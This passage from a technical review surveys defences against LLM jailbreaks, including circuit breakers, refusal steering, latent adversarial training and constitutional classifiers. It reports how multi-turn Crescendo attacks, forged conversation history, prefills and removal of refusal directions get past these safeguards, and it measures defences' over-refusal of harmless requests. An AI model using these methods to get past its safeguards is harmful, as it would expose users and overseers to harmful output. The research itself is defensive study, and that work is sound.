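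Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised both success rates to 100% in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They found that the original attack had been badly tuned, and better tuning alone brought the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. They reached 100% by also generating up to 20 answers per request and counting the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. They checked 20 answers that the judge had called harmful and 20 that it had called harmless, and found one mistake in the first group and three in the second, so the judge does not seem to have inflated the result.

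The same attack also succeeded every time against three other models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the 100% doesn't show that circuit breakers were weaker than the alternatives. Schwinn and Geisler describe the attack as unrealistic against a company's hosted model, where customers can send only text. The result mainly concerns open-weight models, and it matters a good deal there because circuit breakers had looked like one of the few defences that would still work after someone downloaded the model. Circuit breakers do block an easier attack, but not this one. The original researchers had released their code and models and, according to Schwinn and Geisler, helped with the evaluation.

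### Conversations with several turns

Attackers have also got past circuit breakers using ordinary text over several turns. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced human testers a chat window and up to 30 minutes for each of 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three testers tried each request, and they could not use prefills or edit the assistant's earlier replies. They succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against Llama-3 with circuit breakers, while six automated single-message attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%.

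The comparison favours the humans, who had more turns and more ways to vary their approach. But their success rate is, if anything, conservative, because a person had to confirm each jailbreak and a language model judge then rejected about one in nine of those approved. The testers succeeded more often against Cygnet, at 70.4%, although the original paper had reported no successes for the same kinds of automated text attack. Against two other recent defences for Llama-3 they reached 75.4% and 87.9%, so rerouting was the strongest of the four. The study has no figure for the undefended model, so it is impossible to say how much protection the circuit breakers gave.

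Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft made that comparison for one kind of attack. Crescendo, which some of the same researchers had published earlier, is a series of innocent-looking questions that build on the model's own answers until the last answer is harmful. They automated it for ten harmful goals, with about 20 attempts at each. It succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama-3 and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers. The effect varied widely by goal. The rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one weapon-making goal but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another goal. The automatic judge made mistakes, so the figures for single goals are rough. But the overall drop is small compared with the tenfold reduction in the original tests.

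### Why a conversation can hide a harmful answer

Zou and colleagues assumed that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether the model represents the same harmful words the same way in different contexts.

The researchers trained classifiers to tell harmful replies from harmless ones by their representations, using 2,400 examples each from the circuit breakers' own harmful and retain sets. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind. The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations they had conducted by hand and varied how much of each conversation came before the final harmful reply, keeping the reply itself fixed. When only the last question came before the reply, the classifiers usually marked a large share of its tokens as harmful. That share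 usually dropped sharply when one more exchange was added, and tended to fall further as the history grew. With the whole conversation included, the reply's representations lay closer to those of the harmless examples.

The representation of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a recipe is represented differently after a blunt request for a weapon than after several questions about military history. When the researchers replaced the conversation with the blunt request, the share of tokens marked harmful rose again. They argue that each question keeps the model's representations in a harmless region, so it never produces the kind that its circuit breakers learned to disrupt. The harmful training data consisted of short exchanges, which did not cover this case.

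The explanation also accounts for the good results against prefills, where the blunt request and the harmful opening both push the representation towards the region that training covered.

Fabricated history is a harder case. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole earlier conversation, including the assistant's replies, into one user message. The classifiers gave nearly identical results, and the attack generally still worked. The researchers note that this is not a practical attack in itself, because someone has to supply the assistant's replies, but an API customer who can forge history can easily do that. The result agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that role markers have little influence inside a model. It also suggests that a forged history can weaken a circuit breaker even when the template labels it as the user's text.

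Many-shot prompts may cause the same problem. Chen and colleagues measured a similar drift towards the harmless region, though they looked at the question rather than the answer. The ten original tests of circuit breakers included neither many-shot prompts nor forged turns.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on short exchanges might react to something other than harmfulness in a long conversation. They also studied only one attack, and only five conversations in depth. To find out which part of the history makes a harmful reply look harmless to the classifier, they blocked the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier answers. The share of tokens marked harmful rose in some conversations and hardly changed in others, so the user's questions probably account for much of the effect.

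### Harmless requests that break the model

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 harmless messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, and counted broken text as a refusal. Circuit breakers raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. The adversarially trained Mistral refused 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which had no circuit breakers, refused 20.6%.

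Most messages of that kind are far from any sensitive subject, so the test is mild. XSTest would be a harder test, but its prompts were in the retain set, so its results would make the released models look better than they are.

The human testers' reports are less favourable. Several told Li and colleagues that the model collapsed at particular words, and that one collapse spoiled the rest of the conversation. One wrote that a question as general as what doctors do could end in gibberish once the reply mentioned disease. That tester referred to a "virology" defence, so may have been thinking partly of a different model in the study, which had lost its knowledge of dangerous biology. Another thought all the defences in the study were so strict that an ordinary user would look for something else. These are impressions from people who spent their days provoking the models, but they fit the design,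 because a defence that reacts to content will sometimes react to harmless answers that share vocabulary with harmful ones.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough independent measurement in *X-Boundary*. They retrained Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, adding harmful multi-turn conversations to the training data. This worked against multi-turn attacks, cutting Crescendo's success rate from 34% to 10%. But the model also refused far more harmless requests. Its refusal rate rose from 6.8% to 23.6% on XSTest, from 8.0% to 36.0% on OR-Bench and from 13.7% to 52.0% on PHTest, a set of computer-written prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals did about as badly, so the problem is not specific to circuit breakers. MMLU, mathematics and coding scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

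### Drawing a finer boundary

Lu and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to where training places the boundary between harmful and harmless text. A question about a drug's health effects has a representation close to that of a question about making it. Rerouting moves the representations of harmful text away from their original positions, but the loss doesn't train the model to treat nearby harmless text differently unless the retain set happens to cover it.

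Their method, X-Boundary, adds two things. The retain set gains 500 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with helpful answers written by GPT-4o. A separation loss then keeps those answers apart from refusals. With $r'_{\text{ref}}$ for the trained model's representation of a refusal to a harmful request, and $r_{\text{safe}}$ for the original model's representation of a borderline but harmless answer, the loss is

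$$L_{\text{separate}} = \max\left(0,\ \cos(r'_{\text{ref}},\ r_{\text{safe}})\right)$$

The formula uses refusals in place of harmful text because most harmful representations end up in the same place as those of refusals during this training. Keeping the representations of refusals at right angles to those of borderline harmless answers should therefore keep harmful text away from those answers too.

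The researchers added the ingredients to Qwen2.5-7B one at a time. ActorAttack is another automated attack that spreads a harmful goal over several turns.

| Training | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 62.0% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Rerouting on single exchanges | 63.0% | 30.0% | 9.2% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
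| Adding harmful multi-turn conversations | 15.5% | 12.0% | 20.4% | 34.0% | 43.7% |
| Adding borderline harmless prompts | 15.5% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 6.3% | 25.0% |
| Adding the separation loss (X-Boundary) | 17.5% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 5.3% | 15.0% |

Rerouting on single exchanges, the variant closest to the original method, gave only partial protection against multi-turn attacks, as the other two studies found for Llama-3, and had a moderate effect on over-refusal. Adding multi-turn data closed most of the safety gap but caused most of the new refusals. The separation loss then removed many of those refusals while reducing safety very little.

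The improvement on OR-Bench deserves less weight than the others because the extra harmless prompts came from the same source as that test. XSTest is a better guide because people wrote its prompts by hand. On XSTest, the additional data barely helped, but the separation loss reduced refusals from 18.0% to 10.4%. Even with X-Boundary, Qwen refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts on PHTest as it had before any training. The main comparison also has no prefill attack, so it can't show whether the finer boundary keeps the original protection against forced openings.

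Representation bending takes a different route to the same end. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, train with a loss of four terms. Let $v$ be the change in a representation between the original model and the trained one, for safe or unsafe text, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be constants:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_{\text{safe}}\|_2 - a\,\|v_{\text{unsafe}}\|_2 - b\,S + c\,D$$

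The safe term keeps the representations of harmless text in place, and the unsafe term moves those of harmful text as far as possible from where they were. $S$ is the average cosine similarity among the new representations of harmful requests, whether a harmful answer or a refusal follows them. Raising $S$ draws these representations in one direction, close to refusals, so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text. $D$ measures how far the model's predictions on safe text have drifted from the original model's. Unlike rerouting, the unsafe term has no stopping point, so the other terms have to limit it.

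Yousefpour and colleagues report that attack success rates fell by up to 95% with negligible loss of ability, and that their method did better than circuit breakers. They claim the best overall performance against attackers with access to the model's internals, but describe their results against attackers without that access only as reasonable. They aim for a steady refusal, which would at least solve the problem of garbled replies.

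Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, may need more protection than any of these methods provides. Lu and colleagues tested their retrained circuit breakers on two small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On the Llama-based model, the success rate of plain HarmBench requests fell only from 55.4% to 52.8%, and that of ActorAttack, which is spread over several turns, fell from 83.5% to 77.5%. The researchers suggest that reasoning models organise their representations differently. Slow training may also contribute, since they found that their own method, X-Boundary, learns faster. X-Boundary reduced the two rates to 13.3% and 34.0% and left the score on a mathematics test unchanged at 50%.

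## Can refusal be restored inside the model while it reads forced text?

Representation rerouting disrupts a harmful answer, but it does not restore the refusal the model would have given without the attack. Other defences try to restore that refusal. Whoever runs the model reads its activations while it processes forced text, then either strengthens the refusal signal or stops the reply.

### What fades during a prefill

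Researchers usually find the signal for refusing by comparing averages. Let $h(x)$ be a model's representation of a prompt $x$ at one layer and one token. The refusal direction is

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmless}}[h(x)]$$

Activation steering means adding a chosen vector, such as $r$, to a model's representations while it runs. Adding $r$ tends to make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing the part of its representations that lies along $r$ tends to make it answer harmful ones. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), removing that part from Llama-3-8B's representations raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 2.5% to 92.0%.

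Yang and colleagues, who developed the J-Anchor defence, measured two signals at each token from the assistant marker, through the forced text and into the model's own words. One signal tracked refusal, and the other whether the model represented the text as harmful. Both weakened as the forced text went on. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal was still detectable. Once the model began to write, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

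Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found a similar split in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A short agreeable opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A classifier that read the model's state at the end of the request still gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful requests the model then answered, and only 0.055 to harmless ones. The opening could not have changed that earlier state, but the result shows that a strong harm signal did not lead to a refusal.

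Kwon then tried restoring signals inside the model as it processed the forced text and the first words after it. Adding the harm signal over the first half of this stretch restored refusal on 42% of requests. Adding it over the second half, at double strength, restored refusal on only 6%, so an intervention seems to need to start early. Copying in the model's own internal state from a refusal restored refusal on 74% of requests, while a random vector of the same size restored it on none.

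A further test by Kwon casts doubt on the idea that fading refusal causes the harmful answer. Blocking the early part of the reply from drawing on the forced opening cut harmful continuations in a base model from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount elsewhere had no effect. A base model has hardly any refusal to lose, so much of a prefill's power probably comes from the ordinary tendency to continue a text. If so, fading refusal may be largely a side effect. Adding a refusal signal can still help, but it would work by overpowering the prefill rather than by repairing what the prefill damaged. Kwon ran most of these tests on very small models and counted refusals by matching phrases, so the explanation needs testing on larger models.

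### How J-Anchor works

J-Anchor measures refusal with the Jacobian lens, a tool that another research team released in 2026. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens uses the average Jacobian between a middle layer and the final one:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

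Here $h^{\ell}_{t}$ is the representation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and the average runs over many texts and over tokens $t'$ at or after $t$. The lens estimates which words a representation in the middle of the model will make more likely at the end, so it can be used to find the direction at each layer that pushes the model towards words such as "sorry" and "cannot".

Yang and colleagues used the lens to turn a list of refusal words into several directions per layer, and a list of words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" into one harmfulness direction. They scored each token by how closely its representation lined up with a direction, then rescaled the scores using 500 harmless prompts and their replies. A score of 0 is the harmless average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it. The defence then runs in four steps:

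1. At the assistant marker, before any forced text, the system records the refusal score $R_0$ and the harmfulness score $H_0$.
2. It takes the larger of the two scores at three chosen layers and averages them. If the average is 0.75 or less, the model answers with no intervention.
3. Otherwise the system sets a target for refusal, $R^* = \rho \max(R_0, H_0)$, where $\rho$ is 2 or 3 depending on the model.
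4. At each forced token with a score below the target, it adds enough of the refusal direction to make up the difference. Once the model is writing its own words, the system steps in only when the score falls below $R_0$, and then raises it to the target.

Suppose $R_0$ is 1.5, $H_0$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 3. The request passes the check in the second step, and the target is 6. At a forced token where the refusal score has fallen to 0.2, the system adds 5.8. During the reply, it adds nothing as long as the score stays above 1.5. The real method does this separately for each refusal direction, in layers 40% to 85% of the way through the model.

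The example shows that the system does more than restore refusal. The target is four times the original refusal score, so the system would push the model towards refusing even if the prefill had not weakened refusal at all. The target is also high for a request that the model represents as harmful but is not inclined to refuse. This fits the view that such defences overpower the prefill.

### What J-Anchor achieves

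The main tests used three sets of harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. A short prefill, the same for every request, succeeded on 54.1% to 89.0% of requests without the defence and on at most 3.8% with it. Long prefills consisted of the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, written by a model that no longer refused. They succeeded on 83.0% to 94.0% of requests without the defence and on at most 2.5% with it. The defence worked less well on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where long prefills still succeeded on 11.5% of one set of requests, though on no more than 2.5% of the other two.

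J-Anchor does not require training the main model and seems to reduce its usefulness only slightly. Needless refusals on XSTest stayed at 7.6% for Llama, rose from 6.0% to 6.4% for Qwen3.5, and rose from 12.0% to 16.0% for Gemma. On OKTest, another set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the largest rise was from 11.7% to 17.0%, for Qwen3.5. On two mathematics tests of 100 problems each, no model's score changed by more than three points, which could be chance. Yang and colleagues do not report how much time the method adds.

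Those refusal tests used no prefills. The system corrects every low-scoring forced token, but in an ordinary reply it intervenes only when refusal drops below its starting level. It could therefore push harder towards refusal than it did in the tests when a harmless request on a sensitive subject comes with a harmless prefill that sets the format. Developers who use prefills would want to know how often such requests are refused.

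The direction of the push matters in most models, but not all. With random directions and the same rule, short prefills still succeeded 34.5% to 49.5% of the time on Llama and the two Qwen models. On Gemma, random directions cut success from 82.7% to 0.3%, about as well as the real directions did. The Gemma result is therefore not evidence that the method restores refusal, since any large enough disturbance seems to stop the harmful continuation there. Kwon ran into the same problem when replacing the model's whole internal state at the start of the reply. Refusal returned every time, but it also returned when the replacement came from harmless prompts.

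Coalson and Hong give cleaner evidence that restoring refusal can work, from a different attack on an older Gemma model. The attack scrambles the word order of a request and reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity during the reply lowered the attack's success rate to 0.0%, compared with 80.0% with a random vector of the same size.

The Jacobian lens may add little on short prefills. When J-Anchor's rule used an ordinary refusal direction, at most 1.3% of short prefills and 4.5% of long ones succeeded on the three main models. The researchers tuned this variant on the same attacks and benchmarks they used to test it, which gave it an advantage. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from measuring the request before the prefill and correcting continuously afterwards.

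Neither the main tests of J-Anchor nor the appendices include an adaptive attack. The short prefill was a single generic opening, a weaker test than the tailored strategies that Struppek and colleagues used. The tests also ran the Qwen models with their reasoning stage switched off. An attacker who knew about J-Anchor would probably target the reading at the assistant marker, since a request that looks harmless there gets no protection. Such readings can depend heavily on wording. Kwon's classifier gave harmful requests like those in its training data an average score of 0.97, but harmful requests with different phrasing averaged 0.49.

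Forged histories and many-shot prompts are harder to handle because they come before the marker, so they would already influence the first reading. With many-shot prompts, the drift towards the harmless region that Chen and colleagues measured might lower the scores that J-Anchor uses as its reference. The method breaks the link between a prefill and the answer, but nobody has shown that it does so for the rest of the context.

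### Simpler forms of steering

The most basic defence adds the refusal direction to every reply. This does little to stop prefills and makes models refuse far too often. On Llama, 42.8% of short prefills still succeeded on one test set, and needless refusals on XSTest rose from 7.6% to 60.8%, even though Yang and colleagues had halved the standard strength.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews later methods that steer more selectively. CAST steers only when the prompt's activation pattern matches a condition. AdaSteer varies the steering strength according to harmfulness and refusal signals, and SafeSwitch uses a small monitor to turn steering on. AlphaSteer learns a correction that depends on the input and is mathematically constrained to stay close to zero for harmless prompts. ALTSTEER is meant to guide the model from a bare refusal to a helpful alternative.

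CAST and AlphaSteer mostly kept needless refusals low in the J-Anchor comparison, but neither stopped long prefills. On Llama, AlphaSteer cut the success rate of short prefills from 65.2% to 20.5%, but 89.8% of 500-token prefills still succeeded. The steering these methods add may be too weak to outweigh hundreds of forced words. The comparison is less fair on the newer models because AlphaSteer has no official settings for them, so Yang's team adapted settings from other models.

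### Asking the model again partway through

An operator can also restore refusal by inserting the assistant marker again in the middle of a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that this often works. Safety training mostly teaches refusals at the start of a turn, so the marker seems to cue the model to judge the conversation so far. The model's reading at the new marker covers both the request and the reply, unlike J-Anchor's.

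The method has two versions. In the lookahead version, the system pauses at intervals, makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system shows it to the user and ends the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the reply. The probe version generates no extra text. It applies a linear probe to the model's representation at the inserted marker to decide whether to stop.

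The probe is effective because of the marker's position. In a comparison with a probe on the last word the model had written, harmful and harmless conversations became harder to tell apart at that word and easier to tell apart at the marker as replies grew longer. Across several model families, probes at the marker classified more than 99.5% of validation examples correctly.

The long prefills were the beginnings of harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens, written by a GPT model fine-tuned to produce them. With 500 forced tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests, and a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61%. The lookahead raised the refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, and the probe raised it to at least 99.7%. The probe stayed near 100% with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The lookahead also works without access to activations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused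 under 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill without the lookahead, and over 95% with it, even after 500 tokens.

Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the conversation is, because it reuses the model's stored calculations. A few harmful words can still reach the user before a check stops the reply.

### How much does the second check over-refuse?

The table compares these methods using measurements by Yang and colleagues. The first four columns of figures give attack success on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and the last two give needless refusals on XSTest.

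| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, short prefill | Llama-3.1-8B, 500 tokens | Gemma 4, short prefill | Gemma 4, 500 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Gemma 4, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% | 92.3% | 7.6% | 12.0% |
| Fixed refusal direction | 42.8% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 60.8% | 80.0% |
| CAST | 53.4% | 86.9% | 59.1% | 77.6% | 6.8% | 16.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 20.5% | 89.8% | 83.1% | 93.6% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
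| Any-Depth Alignment, lookahead | 1.0% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 40.8% | 37.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 60.4% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 16.0% |

The probe's 60.4% on Gemma 4 isn't directly comparable to the 0.4% that Zhang and colleagues report for Gemma-2-9B on the same test. The 0.4% counts only the prompts the probe flagged and leaves out the 14.0% that Gemma-2 refused by itself. The models also differ, and Yang's team had to train a new probe for Gemma 4. On Llama, they used the original team's probe, and needless refusals rose by less than a percentage point.

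The choice of judge matters even more. The table relies on WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals. When DeepSeek-Flash, a general language model, judged the same replies, the probe's rate on Gemma 4 fell from 60.4% to 12.8%, compared with 9.2% with no defence and 15.6% with J-Anchor. By that judge, the probe over-refused less than J-Anchor on XSTest for all four models. The judges may disagree about replies that the probe cut off, since a fragment can look like either a refusal or an attempt to help. The lookahead's figures also look worse than they should, because Yang's team searched for a broader list of refusal phrases on harmless prompts than on harmful ones.

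The probe lowered mathematics scores on Qwen3.5, from 94 to 86 on the easier test and from 92 to 80 on the harder one, and on Gemma 4, from 94 to 85 on the easier test. Llama's scores did not change. A newly trained probe may therefore interrupt work that has nothing to do with safety, and an operator would need to check it on each new model. On Llama, the results don't clearly favour either the probe or J-Anchor.

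### Training refusal to survive interference

The methods so far change how the model runs. Developers can also train its weights so that refusal survives when something disturbs the model's internal signals. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did this by letting an attacker tamper with the activations during training. For a harmful request $x$, let $y$ be a refusal and $\tilde{y}$ a harmful answer. The attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the refusal likely despite that change:

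$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x;\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big), \qquad \min_\theta\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x;\delta^*),\, y\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the given reply becomes more likely, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The attacker alters only the request's activations, at four layers. A prefill acts on the reply, so a model that resists one has generalised to a kind of interference that its training did not include.

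The method also worked well on Llama-3-8B. Prefills succeeded on 48.8% of requests against the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% after refusal training combined with this method and a related one that disturbs the input representations. The success rate of many-shot prompts strengthened with an optimised string fell from 16.5% to 0.0%. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the training used nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. The researchers tested no model above 10 billion parameters, and they still found jailbreaks by hand, for example by presenting a question about a weapon as schoolwork.

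They found almost no over-refusal. Llama-3-8B answered 99.8% of the harmless requests that GPT-4 had written for the test. Results were much worse on XSTest, where Coalson and Hong measured how many of 50 safe prompts each model answered before and after latent adversarial training. The share fell from 98% to 60% for Llama-3-8B and from 72% to 10% for Llama-2-7B, but only from 94% to 86% for Qwen2.5-14B.

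Coalson and Hong's own method starts from the problem that removing one direction can disable a model's refusals. They call this "fail-open", like a lock that opens when the power is cut. Their training aims for the reverse, "fail-closed", by building several independent ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, the procedure finds a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model. It then removes that direction and all those from earlier rounds while it trains the model to refuse anyway. With the columns of $Q$ spanning the directions found so far, the removal is

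$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

In each round of training, the model has to find another way to refuse. The training also keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model. On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. When the training removed just the latest direction in each round, the same test raised the rate to 97%.

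Six jailbreaks that change only the prompt had an average success rate of 1.6% against the fail-closed models, compared with 2.1% for latent adversarial training, across five models. The fail-closed models also answered more harmless prompts (88.5% compared with 77.6%), but half of that score comes from XSTest, and their training data included 200 other XSTest prompts. Each training step took about two passes through the model, compared with 11 for latent adversarial training.

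The defence was much less consistent against prefills. With 5 to 25 forced tokens, the average attack success rate across the five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was 5.5% or less for three models, but still between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama-3-8B. Yet Llama-3-8B was the most resistant of the five to prompt jailbreaks, which succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, so resistance to disguised requests is a poor guide to resistance to prefills.

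The training may explain the gap because its example refusals start at the first word of the reply, so the model never practises refusing after a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues found the same omission in ordinary safety training. Kwon's results are consistent with this explanation. If a prefill works mainly because models continue text, extra ways to refuse will not help unless something triggers them partway through. This explanation does not show why the other models improved so much, and Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training on prefills as well.

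### Who can use these methods

Like other safeguards outside the weights, J-Anchor, steering and Any-Depth Alignment depend on software around the model, so they protect only models that an operator hosts.

Trained defences remain in the weights after download and give some protection against a user who tampers with refusal. Coalson and Hong removed refusal directions, found in two ways, from several versions of Llama-3-8B. The rates of harmful answers were then 92.0% and 93.0% for the original model, 51.5% and 23.5% after latent adversarial training, and 0.0% and 17.0% after fail-closed training. But a forced opening of about five words still works on the fail-closed Llama more than four times in five, so a user does not need to remove anything.

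## Can a separate classifier stop the answer whatever the context says?

Most of the defences so far try to keep the main model's own next words safe. A separate classifier leaves that model as it is. A forced opening, a forged turn or a long run of bad examples may still lead the model into a harmful answer, but another program scores the text, and the provider withholds the answer if the score passes a threshold. Unlike the added warning that Anthropic described as classification in 2024, this does not depend on how the main model responds. If $c$ is the whole context, including anything the attacker added, then

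$$P(\text{harm reaches the user} \mid c) = P(\text{model writes harm} \mid c) \times P(\text{classifier misses it} \mid c, \text{harm})$$

A good prefill pushes the first factor towards 1, but the defence still works if the second factor stays small for every context an attacker can write. Whether it stays small depends partly on the text the classifier receives.

### Which text each classifier receives

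An input classifier scores the prompt before or while the main model answers. An output classifier scores only the reply, and an exchange classifier scores the reply as the model writes it, together with the prompt.

| | Input classifier | Output classifier | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Scores the request, which the prefill does not change | Scores the words after the prefill, and the prefill too if the provider includes it | Scores the request and the reply together |
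| Fabricated history | Receives the forged turn only if the provider passes on the whole conversation | Does not receive it | Receives it with the reply, if the provider passes on the whole conversation |
| Many-shot prompt | Receives every example | Receives only the final answer | Receives the examples and the answer |

Kwon points out that a prefill cannot affect a classifier that scores only the request, because the prefill doesn't change the request. But such a classifier still has to recognise harmful requests. Kwon's classifier, a linear probe on a small model, flagged every harmful request in one test set and no ordinary harmless ones. It also flagged 12% of the safe XSTest prompts, and training it on more varied harmful requests raised that figure to 64%.

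An output classifier that reads only the reply comes closest to full decoupling, since it gives the same reply the same score whatever came before. But some replies make little sense alone. If a prefill ends in the middle of a harmful recipe, the continuation may be an instruction to heat the mixture for two hours, which could come from a cookbook. The reply can also help a classifier judge the prompt. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a classifier that passes a harmful prompt can flag the same prompt once it also has the reply.

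Classifiers can recognise many harmful answers obtained with prefills without seeing the prefill. Struppek and colleagues judged their attacks with two guard models, which are language models built to classify harmful text. To avoid bias, they showed the guards only the request and the model's continuation. They counted an attack as successful only if a guard called the answer harmful, so the same guard would have blocked that answer if a provider had used it as a filter. This follows from how they defined success, so it gives no information about harmful answers that the guards missed.

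### Training classifiers from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly every harmful question in a field. The system is based on a written list of rules, called a constitution. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with making or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. It also lists harmless subjects, such as household products and school chemistry, so the classifiers learn where the boundary lies.

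A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers filtered out accidental refusals, then generated more examples by translating the originals, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They had another model write further attacks, including long and multi-turn ones, and added harmless text to limit false alarms. To cover a new threat, a developer can edit the rules and generate the data again.

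From this data they trained an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier has to estimate, after each token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. A provider cannot take back a decision to stop a reply, so one high score matters more than many low ones. The training reflects this with

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score at token $t$, $\sigma$ converts it into a probability, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first the classifier learns from every token equally, but later it learns mostly from the highest score so far, which determines when a reply is stopped in real use.

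The main test put these classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used 5,681 attempts to get chemical-weapons information, built with attack techniques kept out of the training data. The model alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and the model with classifiers blocked more than 95%. The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds based partly on results from their own jailbreak collection, so the test may slightly overstate the protection.

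On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also raised computing costs by an estimated 23.7%, based on Anthropic's API prices. Because users read a reply while the model is still writing it, they can see some harmful text before the classifier stops the reply. In a check of about 10,000 attacks, the text that would have appeared before the stop was harmful in 117 cases.

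Anthropic tested an earlier prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for an attack that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. No reported attack got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

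None of the successful attacks used many-shot prompts. Most reworded questions to sound harmless or prompted very long answers that scored well on the marking scheme. This is encouraging because many-shot prompts openly contain harmful text, which gives a classifier plenty to detect. However, it is weaker evidence than a dedicated test, since participants chose their own methods and may have tried many-shot prompts less often.

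### Judging the reply in its context

Classifiers that judge the prompt and the reply separately can find both harmless when the harm is clear only from the two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It scores the prompt first, then scores the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes, always with the prompt as context. They used their input classifier for this without any special training.

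The exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, and the change raised the cost of the safeguards by half. The researchers then cut the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a fraction $p$, the average cost is

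$$c_1 + p\,c_2$$

In their first cascade, $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$ and $p$ was about 10%. The average was about $0.43\,c_2$, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it, so the obvious next step was a first stage that used less compute.

The production system uses a linear probe for that stage, the kind of classifier that Zou and colleagues compared with rerouting. The probe reads activations that the main model has already computed, so $c_1$ is close to zero. In an example with Google's Gemma 3 models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average computation falls to about $0.055\,c_2$, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

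### Teaching a probe when to raise the alarm

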